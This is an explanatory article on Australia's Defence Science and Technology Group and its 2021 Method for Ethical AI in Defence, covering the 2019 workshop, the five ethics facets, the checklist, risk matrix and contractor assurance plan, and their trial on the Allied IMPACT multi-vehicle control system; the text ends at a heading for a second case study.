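# Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and its method for ethical AI in defence

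## What the Defence Science and Technology Group is and how it studies autonomous systems

The Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) is the research organisation of the Australian Department of Defence. It does research for the Australian Defence Force (ADF) and advises it on technology, from electronic warfare and space systems to vehicles that steer themselves. In February 2021 DSTG released *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (the Method), a technical report with five questions for project teams to ask about any military use of artificial intelligence and three tools for answering them. The Method reports the outcome of a single workshop held in 2019 and is not an official position of Defence, the collective name for the department and the ADF.

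DSTG and a research centre called Trusted Autonomous Systems, two of the workshop's three sponsors, were already working on drones, boats and ground vehicles that choose some of their own actions.

### A research body inside the department

DSTG was called the Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO) until 2015. A trade-magazine article, *Capability Mandate for Defence Chief Scientist*, put its staff at just over 2,100 in 2021. *Australia's DSTG Prepares for Future Challenges and Opportunities* (Defcros News, 2026) gives about 2,300 full-time employees, with a base in Canberra and a presence in every state and territory. Professor Tanya Monro leads the organisation as Chief Defence Scientist.

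The Australian Department of Defence's *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2026) give the defence science and technology program A$558.9 million for the 2026–27 financial year, a little under one per cent of the department's A$60.6 billion. About 70 per cent of the program's money is for staff pay. The department expects the program to spend A$827.6 million in 2029–30, but only A$37 million of the increase is for pay, and nearly all the rest is for physical assets and suppliers. The department judges the program mainly by the share of approved equipment projects that are on track and by targets for industry grants, exports and local manufacturing. Only one performance measure mentions science, a commitment to maintain investment in it.

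DSTG helps Defence choose equipment, maintain it and use it on operations, and it coordinates science for the national security agencies. Every two years it publishes the Strategic Science and Technology Outlook, which surveys emerging technologies and the threats and opportunities they bring (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). Its scientists also work alongside serving personnel. Admiral Mark Hammond, Chief of the Defence Force, recalled at a press conference in August 2026 that a DSTG scientist was aboard the first time he went to sea in an Australian submarine (Australian Department of Defence, 2026).

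### Autonomy, trust and law

The University of Queensland's law school explains that philosophers and lawyers use "autonomy" to mean self-government, and that people who argue about regulation often misunderstand each other because they mean different things by the word. The law school treats autonomy as a matter of degree that applies to particular tasks. For example, a drone might hold its own course and avoid collisions while a person picks every place it searches. Human-autonomy teaming means that people and partly self-directing machines share a task in this way.

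International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict and, among other things, requires fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This assessment is called an Article 36 review.

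DSTG and its partners describe much of their work on such machines as "trusted autonomy". The aims of Trusted Autonomous Systems, as given in the Queensland Government's science directory entry *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)*, indicate that the label covers machines that can look after themselves and survive, set their own course of action, and take account of the people and circumstances around them. Glen Schafer, the centre's chief executive, used "trust" in a more practical sense when he told Defence Connect in 2024 that users will not accept a technology they do not trust, and that a technology without users becomes obsolete. An operator can trust a machine that does not deserve it or refuse one that does, so evidence that people accept a system does not show that it works.

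### Trusted Autonomous Systems

Trusted Autonomous Systems was Australia's first Defence Cooperative Research Centre, a type of body through which Defence, companies and universities do research together. Australian Defence Magazine reported that its founding members were BAE Systems Australia, RMIT University, the company DefendTex and the Department of Defence, represented by DSTG. The federal government committed A$50 million over seven years through its Next Generation Technologies Fund, and the Queensland government also contributed money. The centre formally launched on 22 May 2018 at a robotics conference in Brisbane, according to the defence magazine ADBR.

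By 2024 the centre had delivered 23 projects, six of them with money from the federal fund. Thales Australia worked on teams of underwater and surface vessels that clear mines ahead of a landing. Austal fitted automated systems to a retired patrol boat, and BAE Systems developed software that lets several ground vehicles carry out a mission together while watching for threats. Most public information about these projects comes from the centre and its partners. The successes that Defence Connect lists are largely commercial, such as follow-on investment and military purchase orders, which are evidence of demand but not of how well the machines perform.

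The centre also paid for research on ethics and law. In 2019 the University of Queensland and UNSW Canberra, a campus of the University of New South Wales, began a five-year, A$9 million study of how to build ethical and legal requirements into autonomous military systems such as self-driving vehicles. The University of Queensland, in *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019), called it the world's biggest investment in the social dimension of military robotics. Its members included the legal scholar Rain Liivoja, at Queensland, and Jai Galliott, at New South Wales. The work ran from January 2019 to June 2024, according to the University of Queensland's *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems* page.

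Some of this thinking reached engineers directly. Liivoja wrote a short article with staff of the centre and Stephen Bornstein, of the company Athena AI, about the development of the company's product, also called Athena AI, which combines computer vision with advice to a human decision-maker. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) draw lessons from considering ethics throughout development instead of checking for it at the end. One of them sold the product and the employer of several others had funded the project, so the article is more useful as a description of practice than as a test of it.

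Defence intended the centre to be temporary. The Defence Science and Technology Group said early on that such centres would run for five to seven years, with one possible extension of up to three years. The centre launched in 2018, so a seven-year term would end in 2025. In 2024 it was already calling part of its output a legacy: a toolkit on responsible AI for defence, an online hub for operators of uncrewed vehicles and a code of practice for autonomous vessels. Schafer hoped the centre could continue to play a role.

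Defence has since turned to another model, a national scheme of Defence Research Centres announced in its 2024 science strategy. AuManufacturing described the scheme as a way to link industry with researchers and Defence scientists. The government set up the first centre in August 2026, as Singsit reported in *Australia sets up first Defence Research Centre to boost defence tech* (2026).

### Allied IMPACT: one operator and 17 vehicles

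The best-documented example of DSTG's work on human-autonomy teaming is Allied IMPACT, or AIM. Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada built this control system together under The Technical Cooperation Program, through which the Five Eyes countries (those four and New Zealand) share defence research. They tried it in coastal scenarios at the Autonomous Warrior 2018 exercise. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) describe the system in detail in *Case Study* because they later used it to try out the Method.

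A single uncrewed vehicle usually needs a team of around four people, so a force that buys more vehicles soon runs short of operators. The four countries built AIM to find out whether one person could direct many vehicles of different kinds, in the air and elsewhere, even when the vehicles belonged to different countries. They started from an American research testbed called IMPACT and added seven software modules to it.

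When something needs attention, the operator of AIM calls a "play" instead of steering a vehicle. The term comes from American football, where each player knows from a keyword which role to take. "Inspect a point" is one play and "search an area" is another. AIM then proposes a vehicle and a plan for the job. A module called COMPACT can compare the plan with the force's operating policies, which in 2018 were rules on using airspace and keeping routes apart. The operator then decides whether to approve the proposal. Another module lets the operator add or remove vehicles during a mission.

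The software does some work alone. It monitors plans in progress, sends idle vehicles to patrol the base, and can carry out high-priority tasks when necessary. The operator must approve the choice of vehicle and the mission plan. The design is deliberately slower for weapons. Before a weapon release, a module called Authority Pathway takes the operator through nine required steps based on the laws of armed conflict. Other modules brief the operator, answer questions about the reasons for the system's recommendations, and record where data came from and who or what altered it.

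Gaetjens and colleagues point out that commanders approve AIM's autonomous functions in advance, as part of the system's design, so even a task that AIM performs without an operator's approval has had some kind of human authorisation. The difference is in who gives the authorisation and when. An operator who approves a plan can see the situation in which the vehicle will act, while a commander who approves a function weeks earlier has to imagine it.

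At Autonomous Warrior, the partners got 22 components working together, and a single operator managed 17 vehicles. The claim that one AIM operator could replace upwards of 68 people comes from multiplying those 17 vehicles by about four people each. Nobody tested it by comparing one operator with 68 people doing the same job.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the number. AIM was a proof of technology that its developers never intended for deployment, and they had to join modules from several countries in a short time for the exercise. Many features that a deployable system would need were rudimentary or missing, and parts of the architecture were weaker than they could have been. The multiplication is also valid only if AIM did everything a vehicle's crew does. Yet Gaetjens and colleagues list the work of the sensor operator, who watches the video and other feeds from a vehicle,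 among the jobs that a future system might automate. If the usual team of four includes that person, some of the 68 would still have been needed. The exercise established that the software could be integrated and that one person could task 17 vehicles in a demonstration, but not how that person would cope with lost communications, an enemy and a long shift.

By 2022, DSTG's researchers were also developing ways to gauge an operator's mental workload from their voice and eye movements, so that software could respond when the load became too great. The software might hold back less urgent information, pass new tasks to a colleague or do more of the tasks itself. The drawback of the last option is that the software would take on the most work when the operator was least able to check it.

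A more recent, smaller trial had the same division of labour. In June 2026 the Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported on a three-week experiment on Salisbury Plain in England under AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Soldiers assigned areas of interest, and swarms of up to six drones divided each area among themselves, scanned it and sent back images. Earlier exercises had used two drones. DSTG engineers worked with the soldiers to assess the swarming and improve the software's recognition of targets in woodland. The department reported that recognition improved over the trial but gave no error rates.

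### Who pays for the research and who steers it

Several schemes have shaped this work. The Next Generation Technologies Fund paid for Trusted Autonomous Systems. *More, together*, the strategy for the years to 2030, came next. In the executive summary, on its *Defence S&T Strategy* page, the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) promised "a major transformation" in how it works with the country's other researchers. The strategy grouped research into large missions called STaR Shots, and Gaetjens and colleagues linked their questions about what an operator needs to know to the STaR Shot on agile command and control. The Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator followed in 2023, to get new technology to the forces faster. The Australian Department of Defence's *Accelerating Asymmetric Advantage* (2024) lists six innovation teams, including DSTG and the accelerator. Defence replaced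 that strategy on 4 August 2026.

The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) has six priorities: artificial intelligence, autonomous systems, undersea warfare, quantum technologies, high-energy lasers, and a joint category for hypersonic weapons and long-range fires. The one-page summary of the department's *Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2024) already listed "Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy", but only among the technologies that Australia pursues with its AUKUS partners. EX2, a defence news outlet, therefore slightly overstates the change when it calls artificial intelligence an all-new priority.

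The priority called "Trusted Autonomy" in 2024 is now called "autonomous systems". The change probably doesn't mean that trust matters less. The ADF still seeks "sophisticated and trusted autonomy", according to a passage of the full strategy quoted in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, and the planned work includes certifying AI software.

For DSTG, the change is mostly one of emphasis. Monro called the strategy "an evolution, not a revolution". She said Defence would set clear priorities and invite companies and universities to help design research programs from the start. Hammond told industry to begin those conversations with DSTG, among others. Defence also wants ideas to become operational capability sooner. *Launch of the 2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026) names the Ghost Bat uncrewed aircraft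 and the Ghost Shark undersea vehicle as examples of what the priorities should support. A project like AIM, which nobody meant to deploy, might be harder to justify on that basis, although the strategy still allows for longer-term research and for immature technologies that could advance quickly.

Monro said AI helps the forces when a decision is urgent and there is too much information for a person to process, and that it remains a tool in the hands of the expert and the "war fighter". The strategy extends to more contested uses, requiring the ADF, according to Information Age, to be prepared to adopt AI in command and control and in targeting systems. When a journalist asked Hammond on launch day whether he would support an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, he replied that this was a decision for government.

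## How the 2019 workshop produced five questions about military AI

Plan Jericho, the Royal Australian Air Force's innovation programme, started work on an AI ethics workshop in 2018. DSTG and Trusted Autonomous Systems joined as partners in early 2019, and the three ran the workshop in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August. According to *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2021), 104 people from 45 organisations attended. Kate Devitt, who trained as a philosopher and worked for both DSTG and Trusted Autonomous Systems, organised the academics and scientists. Wing Commander Michael Gan of Plan Jericho organised the military side.

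About a dozen of the organisations were universities and another dozen were parts of Defence. (DSTG is listed twice, so the true total is probably 44.) Arms companies such as BAE Systems and Thales attended, as did the International Committee of the Red Cross, but the list includes no group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. In The Strategist's *Ethical AI for Defence*, an attendee said the general view was that the ethical issues were "significant but manageable". The attendee was not surprised by this, given how much of the sponsorship came from Defence, but also heard a range of opinions, including some doubt about the value of AI.

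### Why the result was a set of questions

Reports at the time indicated that the workshop would produce principles. Technology Decisions' *Experts meet to discuss ethical military use of AI* (2019) described experts gathering to develop and analyse them. Computerworld reported the same month that a draft set of guiding principles already existed and that Defence's position would appear in a chapter of military doctrine.

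The Method has five questions instead of a list of principles. Attendees had noted that existing lists of principles differ in type and justification, and that principles can contradict each other. For example, a principle of transparency conflicts with the secrecy that a military supply chain may need. An engineer can't tell from a list alone which should give way, so the organisers chose to give project teams questions to ask, topics to consider and methods to try. They may have settled on this late. The facets are still named "Governable" and "Trusted" in some of the Method's cross-references, and those names would suit principles better than questions.

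The same question can apply to a missile and to payroll software, which is useful for an organisation that wants both. But a team that gives a poor answer to "How is AI controlled?" has not broken a rule, so someone else must decide whether the answer is good enough. Jai Galliott, who spoke at the workshop, preferred principles to questions. In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt propose 11 principles for designers to embed in military systems.

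### Eight tables and a voting platform

The organisers wanted the discussion to cover more than autonomous weapons, so they assigned each table a different context of AI use. Four contexts were close to combat: force application (attacking), force protection, force sustainment (supply, repair and medical care) and situational understanding. Three concerned running the organisation: personnel, enterprise logistics and business process improvement. The eighth context was "other".

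They adapted these from the ADF's six official warfighting functions, leaving out command. Devitt and colleagues call this omission "somewhat controversial" because significant evidence indicates that AI will affect command more than any other function. They explain that command overlaps with everything else and would have confused participants from outside the military. Command returned later as a topic, but no table had it as its subject.

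The organisers did not define AI but gave examples for each context, from autonomous weapons to chatbots that answer questions about policy. This kept the discussion broad, but people who voted on the same statement about AI in attack could have had different systems in mind, such as a missile or a planning tool.

The procedure had these steps:

1. Before the workshop, the organisers opened an online platform called BetterBeliefs and posted some hypotheses to get people started. They adapted some from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of principles from the engineering body IEEE.
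2. At the workshop, each table heard a short briefing, discussed its context and looked for an ethical problem. One session dealt with military decisions and another with human psychology. A third asked for reasons why civilian ethics principles might fail in a military setting.
3. Participants posted hypotheses, meaning simple statements that a reasonable person could accept or reject, preferably with words such as "ought", "only" or "never". They did not have to believe what they posted.
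4. They attached evidence for or against each hypothesis, with a link. Anything from a Wikipedia article to a peer-reviewed paper was acceptable.
5. They rated the quality of other people's evidence with stars and voted hypotheses up or down. The platform stayed open until 31 August.

The organisers used a platform partly because, in earlier uses, quieter people had welcomed a safe place to work out their ideas and junior staff had contributed more than their seniors. They also drew on Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree that should change with the evidence. On this view, a result is easier to defend when more people, and more varied people, have assessed it independently.

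The participants' independence is doubtful, because they talked at their tables before they voted and the platform displays how much support a hypothesis already has. The platform's designers list conformity, the habit of voting for what is already popular, among the behaviours that moderators should watch for (Devitt, Pearce and colleagues, 2021, *A Bayesian social platform for inclusive and evidence-based decision making*).

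### How a hypothesis passed

Fifty-six people used the platform. They posted 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, rated evidence 637 times and cast 964 votes. The software then gave each hypothesis two scores.

"Degree of belief" measures how far users agree with a hypothesis, from 0 (complete disbelief) to 1 (certainty). "Weight of evidence" combines the amount of evidence with its rated quality and has no upper limit. Evidence against a hypothesis cancels evidence for it.

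To pass, a hypothesis needed all of the following:

- a weight of evidence above 7
- a degree of belief above 0.8
- more than 2 items of evidence
- more than 11 contributors.

In an invented example, 12 people vote on the statement "AI should never choose a target alone". If 10 agree, the share in favour is 10/12, or 0.83, and the statement passes the test of belief. If 9 agree, the share is 0.75 and it fails.

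The real calculation is probably a little stricter. The Method describes degree of belief as based on the proportion of users who agree, but Devitt and colleagues explain in their paper on the platform that the software makes a Bayesian estimate, which is more cautious when votes are few. In their sample data, a hypothesis with nine votes for and one against scores 0.8, not 0.9. The exact formula is not public, but all nine hypotheses in the sample fit a textbook one: (votes in favour + 1) / (all votes + 2). Under that formula, 10 votes in favour out of 12 would score 0.79 and fail, so a hypothesis with 12 voters would need 11 in favour. The sample also counts contributors separately from votes, so a hypothesis with 12 contributors may not have 12 voters.

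The average hypothesis drew only about 11.5 votes and 2.7 pieces of evidence, close to the minimum for passing, so one more table of voters could have changed many results. Nearly half of the attendees, 48 people, did not use the platform. Devitt and colleagues call the data "patchy (as expected)" and mention the short time available and the absence of data from the speakers. But they name only 19 speakers and facilitators, too few to account for the 48 people who did not take part.

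I think a more serious problem is the way evidence cancels out.

A hypothesis with strong evidence on both sides scores near zero, the same as one that nobody investigated. The filter therefore favoured statements that participants already agreed on, though people at an ethics workshop might learn most from the statements they don't agree on. Devitt and colleagues left the remaining hypotheses for later study. None of the Method's nine appendices lists the 84 hypotheses with their scores, so readers cannot trace a topic back to the votes behind it.

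Devitt also had a personal interest in the platform. She had led its design at the Queensland University of Technology, which owns it, and was chief executive of BetterBeliefs Pty Ltd, the company that licensed it. The Method discloses this in an appendix. Defence used the platform free of charge, with a DSTG official's approval. Devitt told the participants about her interest and promised to stay out of commercial discussions about the platform while on DSTG duties. Although Defence paid nothing, a free trial can still be good publicity. The platform's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which the OECD does not vet, presents the Defence work as a case study.

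### From hypotheses to five facets

After the workshop, the organisers consulted DSTG, the ADF and Trusted Autonomous Systems, and compared the hypotheses that had survived the votes with existing ethical frameworks. They then formed 20 topics and grouped them under five facets. One of the frameworks was the IEEE document that had supplied some of the starting hypotheses, so any agreement between it and the facets is weak evidence that either is right.

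| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Command, education |
| Governance | How is AI controlled? | Transparency, confidence, effectiveness, human factors, resilience, integration, scope |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Safety, test and evaluation, supply chain, sovereign capability, authority pathway, misuse and risks, data subjects |
| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | De-escalation, protected symbols and surrender |
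| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Accountability, explainability |

**Responsibility.** A commander is accountable for what a force does, but many people shape what an AI system does, including those who program, buy and deploy it. The person nearest an accident can end up taking the blame for all of them. The Method calls this a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, because the operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Participants suggested spreading responsibility across everyone who helped cause a decision, which is fairer to the operator but makes it harder to find any one person who must answer for the result. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2022) adds a legal limit: only humans have legal responsibilities, and individuals can be criminally liable under international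 law. Participants also thought that commanders need an early education in AI, since they cannot answer for a system they do not understand.

**Governance.** Australia's main way of controlling weapons is a system of control that covers each weapon from design to after-action evaluation. Control is harder for some defensive systems, which must respond to an attack faster than a person can react. In those cases, a human in the loop may make the outcome worse. A complex machine can also confuse people even when they have plenty of time. Participants therefore considered whether AI should report how confident it is in its advice. But a program trained only to tell tanks from trucks may label an ambulance a truck with high confidence, because it has no category for ambulances. A useful report would also have to indicate whether the object belongs to any category the program was trained on.

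The Method uses a model of trust that Devitt had developed in earlier work, drawing on research into trust between people. Trust has two parts: competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). Someone can judge a person or system high on one and low on the other. A passenger may think a human driver more honest but less skilled than a self-driving car, and people rely on Google Maps without trusting Google with their data. Machines have no integrity of their own, so in practice integrity refers to the people and organisations behind them. Devitt and colleagues offer the model as a way to interpret the workshop's results, not as one of its findings.

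The Method's discussion of the USS *Vincennes* shows why competence is not enough. In 1988 the American warship shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew mistook it for a fighter. The ship's computer readouts had correctly indicated a civilian flight, but the commanding officer believed that a coordinated attack was under way. Devitt and colleagues suggest that an AI that combined the evidence and displayed the alternative explanation might have prevented this. That would have worked only if the officer had had time to look at the display and had trusted it over his own judgment.

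On law, participants argued that AI could recognise signs of surrender and protected symbols such as the red cross. *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) had already made the case for "minimally just" weapons, which would only block attacks that are clearly forbidden. Such a weapon might turn away from a hospital or an airliner. It would not have to judge which attacks are right, which is much harder. Jason Scholz ran Trusted Autonomous Systems and co-wrote the Method, and Galliott spoke at the workshop, so the topic's appearance in the results is not independent support for their idea.

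The obvious objection is that an enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Faking a protected symbol to gain an advantage is perfidy, a breach of international humanitarian law, but the Method notes that armed groups have already used ambulances as bombs. A weapon that never attacks anything bearing the symbol would not hit the disguised truck, but one that sometimes does may hit a real hospital. The safeguard can only stop attacks, though, so if it misses a genuine symbol, the weapon is no more dangerous than an ordinary one, provided that its operators have not become less careful because they rely on it.

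**Traceability.** Participants wanted investigators to be able to "rewind" a decision after something goes wrong and see which people, software and data contributed to it. The Method's example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose automated flight-control software contributed to hundreds of deaths after operators and testing authorities received too little information about it. But a record does not settle whether a decision was wrong, because a sound decision made under uncertainty can still end badly. Careless decisions can also escape review if they happen to end well. Explanations can be risky too, because some make people less sceptical of the machine.

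### Comparison with the civilian and American principles

In 2019, the Australian government published eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles for civilian use, and the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the US Department of Defense, proposed five principles that the department adopted in February 2020. The Method matches both sets of principles to its facets.

| Facet | Australian civilian principles | US defence principles |
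|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Wellbeing; human-centred values | Responsible |
| Governance | Transparency and explainability | Governable |
| Trust | Reliability and safety; fairness; privacy and security; contestability | Equitable; reliable |
| Law | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Traceability | Accountability | Traceable |

The American list is very close to the facets. The civilian list differs more, partly because some of its principles change meaning in war. Fairness forbids unfair discrimination between people, while international humanitarian law requires soldiers to discriminate between combatants and civilians. Contestability means that people can challenge the output of an AI system that significantly affects them, which is hard to offer to the target of an attack. Participants thought Defence should work out where challenges are possible and tell the public where its rules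 differ from civilian ones.

The Method's table shows no equivalent to the law facet in any of the frameworks it compares. This difference in emphasis is real but smaller than it appears, because American forces must obey the law of armed conflict whether or not it is included in a list of AI principles. The Australian and IEEE principles also refer to human rights, which are partly a matter of law, and the table places them under responsibility. In a later comparison that includes the OECD framework, which the Method's table omits, Devitt and Copeland match the law facet to the OECD's principle that AI should respect the rule of law. They also move accountability from traceability to governance, which leaves traceability without an explicit civilian counterpart.

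## The checklist, the risk matrix and the assurance plan, and how they fared in trials

People at the workshop agreed that Defence needed a practical way to manage ethical risk in AI projects. The organisers developed three tools: a checklist, a risk matrix and a plan for contractors called the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP). Devitt and colleagues point out that developers already have to document technical risks, and wanted similar documents for ethical risks early enough to affect the design. The tools were still under internal review when DSTG published the Method.

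The Defence Science and Technology Group's summary of the Method describes the checklist, risk matrix and assurance plan as tools for AI project managers and their teams. The people who build or buy a system would therefore also assess it.

### The checklist

The checklist is the simplest tool. A team starts with what it knows about its project and works through six steps:

1. Describe the military context in which the AI will work.
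2. Explain the types of decision that the AI will support.
3. Explain how the AI will work with human operators, and what will protect it against misuse.
4. Explain which framework or frameworks the team will use.
5. Employ subject experts to guide development, for example in military ethics, law or data science.
6. Employ suitable verification and validation techniques, meaning checks that the system meets its specification and does the job that users need.

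Most of the guidance is in footnotes and appendices. For step 2, the team can use a system for classifying decisions developed by Tristan Perez, a researcher at Trusted Autonomous Systems. Choosing whether to fire at a hostile target is a single decision, while guiding a missile is a series of decisions over time. A pursuit between two aircraft is a game, because each side's best move depends on what the other does. The classification is useful because small errors can build up over a series of decisions that each look harmless.

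Step 4 is ambiguous about which kind of framework a team should name. A footnote refers the team to sets of principles such as Australia's civilian ones. But if a project builds moral reasoning into machines, Devitt and colleagues also want it to name a moral theory, such as consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. A team could complete the step by naming either kind. The checklist has no pass mark or designated reviewer, so the quality of its output depends entirely on the team's answers.

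### The risk matrix

The matrix is a table with eight columns and one row for each project activity. The right-hand column below gives an invented example for a project to build an image classifier that flags military vehicles in drone video.

| Column | What the team enters | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | The work the team is doing | Train the classifier to recognise military trucks |
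| Ethical issue to be addressed | The issue, with its facet and topic | The classifier may label ambulances as military trucks (law: protected symbols and surrender) |
| Risks | The risk to the project's objectives if nobody deals with the issue | High: the system could fail its Article 36 review |
| Actions | The specific steps the team will take | Add images of ambulances, including dirty and half-hidden ones, then test on new footage |
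| Timeline | When the team will do this | First and second quarters |
| Outcome | The result the team wants | Fewer mislabelled ambulances than a limit agreed with a military lawyer |
| Assignee | Who is responsible | Machine-learning lead |
| Status | Progress so far | Images ready, testing not started |

The matrix is more demanding than the checklist because someone has to take responsibility for each risk and report on it. The Method's sample row is much vaguer than the one above. It gives the issue as unjust bias in an algorithm, the risk as "High" and the person responsible as "Stakeholder #1". The outcome is a lower risk to the project, for example through more "stakeholder buy-in", which a team could gain without reducing the bias.

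The risks column has a similar weakness, because the team rates the danger to the project's objectives and not to the people the system might harm. The two dangers often coincide, as they do for the ambulance. But a flaw that endangered civilians without delaying the project could get a low rating. The matrix also has no column for the risk that remains after the team has acted, or for who decides that this risk is acceptable.

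### The assurance plan

The LEAPP is for larger programs. The Method includes a draft data item description, the document in a Defence contract that specifies what a supplier's plan must contain. The contractor writes the plan. Defence uses it to follow progress, assess risk and prepare its own work, including Article 36 reviews. The main contents are:

- the setting in which the software will work and the decisions it will make or support
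- how it will work with operators, and its safeguards against misuse
- the ethical frameworks behind it, and the legal and ethical experts who guided its development
- how the contractor will test its legal and ethical aspects, and at which design milestones
- how the contractor will manage subcontractors
- how legal and ethical requirements will shape the training of operators and maintainers
- plans for a legal and ethical working group, if the contract requires one.

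Much of this restates the checklist in contractual language. The contractor must also describe its methods for answering the five facet questions, from who is responsible for AI to how the AI's actions are recorded. The draft requires only the methods, so a contractor could describe a good procedure for assigning responsibility without naming anyone responsible.

Defence could not have put this draft straight into a contract. A program needs a LEAPP when its ethical risk is "above a certain threshold", but the Method doesn't set the threshold or explain how to score the risk. The only document the template cites is an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI", with "XXXX" where the document number should be, so a contractor would promise to meet legal and ethical requirements it couldn't look up. The template is marked as an example only, not approved for official use. Devitt and colleagues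 planned to collect comments from Defence and industry before anyone considered it for contracts.

*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), which analyses British, American and Australian defence documents, including the Method, makes the broader objection that the language of trust and ethics draws attention away from political questions, such as whom a military will use AI against and why, and towards the technical question of how to build it well. The tools fit this description, as none of them specifies a result that would stop a project. But project teams don't choose Australia's wars, and it would be unreasonable to expect a checklist to settle whether a war is just. The objection would be stronger if Defence treated a completed checklist as proof that a system is acceptable, but the article does not trace how such documents affect military decisions.

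### The first application: an imagined version of Allied IMPACT

The first formal application of the Method was a case study of Allied IMPACT (AIM), the system one operator used to manage 17 vehicles in 2018. Dianna Gaetjens, on secondment from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, worked on the case study full time from 16 November 2020 to 14 February 2021. The work began before DSTG released the Method.

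Gaetjens and colleagues imagined a version of AIM that Defence could deploy, because the real AIM was a research system with known technical faults and there was little point in listing them. The imagined version had additional software to monitor the operator's mental workload and to do the work of the people who watch the vehicles' sensor feeds.

The team adapted the checklist but did not use the matrix or the LEAPP. To establish the military context and the types of decision, Gaetjens read documents from the 2018 trial, interviewed six specialists and saw a demonstration of AIM. Two of the six were the study's co-authors, Kate Devitt and Christopher Shanahan. The team then examined the imagined system under each of the 20 topics, drawing partly on problems operators had reported in 2018. They wrote seven scenarios for the most serious risks.

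In one scenario, two operators do the same busy training exercise. Operator A is tired after overtime and responds slowly. The software detects a high workload, so it takes over assigning vehicles and shortens its on-screen messages. Its rules say it must never reassign a vehicle that a human has tasked, and Operator A had earlier sent several on low-priority jobs. When urgent tasks arrive, the software can choose only from the remaining vehicles, and its choices get worse as fewer are left. By the time Operator A notices, changing the assignments would disrupt missions already under way, and several missions fail. Operator B is alert, so the software never takes over, and B has a much higher success rate.

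Relieving a tired operator and respecting a human's orders are both sensible rules, but here they conflict. Gaetjens and colleagues ask whether Operator A should face any consequences, and when a person should have to approve routine tasks that are harmless individually but matter in combination. The software could ask permission to move the low-priority vehicles, but that would interrupt someone who is already overloaded.

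In one of the more dramatic scenarios, a cyberattack disables the software and leaves a single operator with 30 vehicles, which would normally need about 120 people. Gaetjens and colleagues did not try any of the scenarios with operators, so the scenarios are useful for discussion but do not show how likely the failures are.

### What the study found

For Defence as a whole, the study identified policy gaps in accountability, training and data. When human staff propose a plan, an operator can assume that people assessed it along the way, but a recommendation from software may come with little explanation of how it was produced. Gaetjens and colleagues wanted Defence to decide how much an operator must know about a recommendation before it is fair to hold the operator accountable for approving it. They also asked whether engineers should share responsibility.

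They argued that commanders need training in how a system reaches its recommendations as well as in how to operate it, and that developers should know when their ADF colleagues will have to answer for what the software does. A data policy would cover, for example, whether the personnel department may use workload data in promotion decisions. In one scenario, an operator loses a promotion because the eye tracker records an involuntary eye movement as inattention.

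Gaetjens and colleagues are more tentative about these gaps in the body of the study than in its executive summary. They did not have time to examine Defence's existing policies thoroughly, and they accept that some of the gaps may already have been filled. Defence has since set rules on accountability in its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026).

The findings for developers are more specific. AIM's operator chooses from a limited set of plays. If none suits the situation, the operator may have to accept a poor one and answer for the result, even though the system showed no better option. Letting operators design new plays during a mission might help, but they would need training to depart from the system's advice with confidence. Hiding information from a busy operator creates the same difficulty, because a hidden message may turn out to be vital.

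Gaetjens and colleagues also suggest that a less efficient algorithm may help more than the fastest or most accurate one if its method is closer to how people ought to make the decision. "The most technically advanced solution might not actually be the best solution," Gaetjens said in the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Ethical AI within Defence* (2022).

### Criticisms of the Method

Gaetjens and colleagues called the Method comprehensive and effective, and found the individual topics especially helpful for seeing a risk from different angles. They did not compare it with another method, or with what a careful engineer would find without one. They also had several criticisms:

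- There are too many topics to study equally, and some will not matter for a given system.
- There is no glossary, although the Method uses some terms in unusual ways. "Accountability", for example, mostly means keeping records of decisions, while many readers would expect it to mean who must answer for them.
- The instructions for the tools are thin. The study recommends a guidebook for each tool, with examples of every step.
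- There is no clear link between the facets and the tools. A team that has studied resilience, for instance, doesn't know where on the checklist to put what it learned.

They also noticed that the law facet covers only de-escalation, protected symbols and surrender, and that no topic addresses data as a whole or a person's ability to challenge a decision.

Gaetjens and colleagues propose rating each topic from 1 to 3 to help teams set priorities. A 1 means the topic is irrelevant or the risk is minimal, a 2 means medium risk, and a 3 means a significant risk that the team must address before deployment. The team would study the 3s first, then the 2s if it had time. Defence could also use the ratings to set the missing threshold for the LEAPP, for example by requiring a plan whenever any topic scores 3, although Gaetjens and colleagues do not suggest this.

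A team must rate the topics before it has studied them, so it may give a 1 to a topic it does not understand. Gaetjens and colleagues had expected the scenarios to show which facets mattered most. Instead, the scenarios raised problems that cut across topics, and going back through all 20 topics revealed further risks. A quick rating at the start might have missed some of these risks.

To connect the facets to the checklist, they suggest summarising each topic in three or four questions. That would make 60 to 80 questions, so the rating would be even more necessary.

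### The second application: Athena AI

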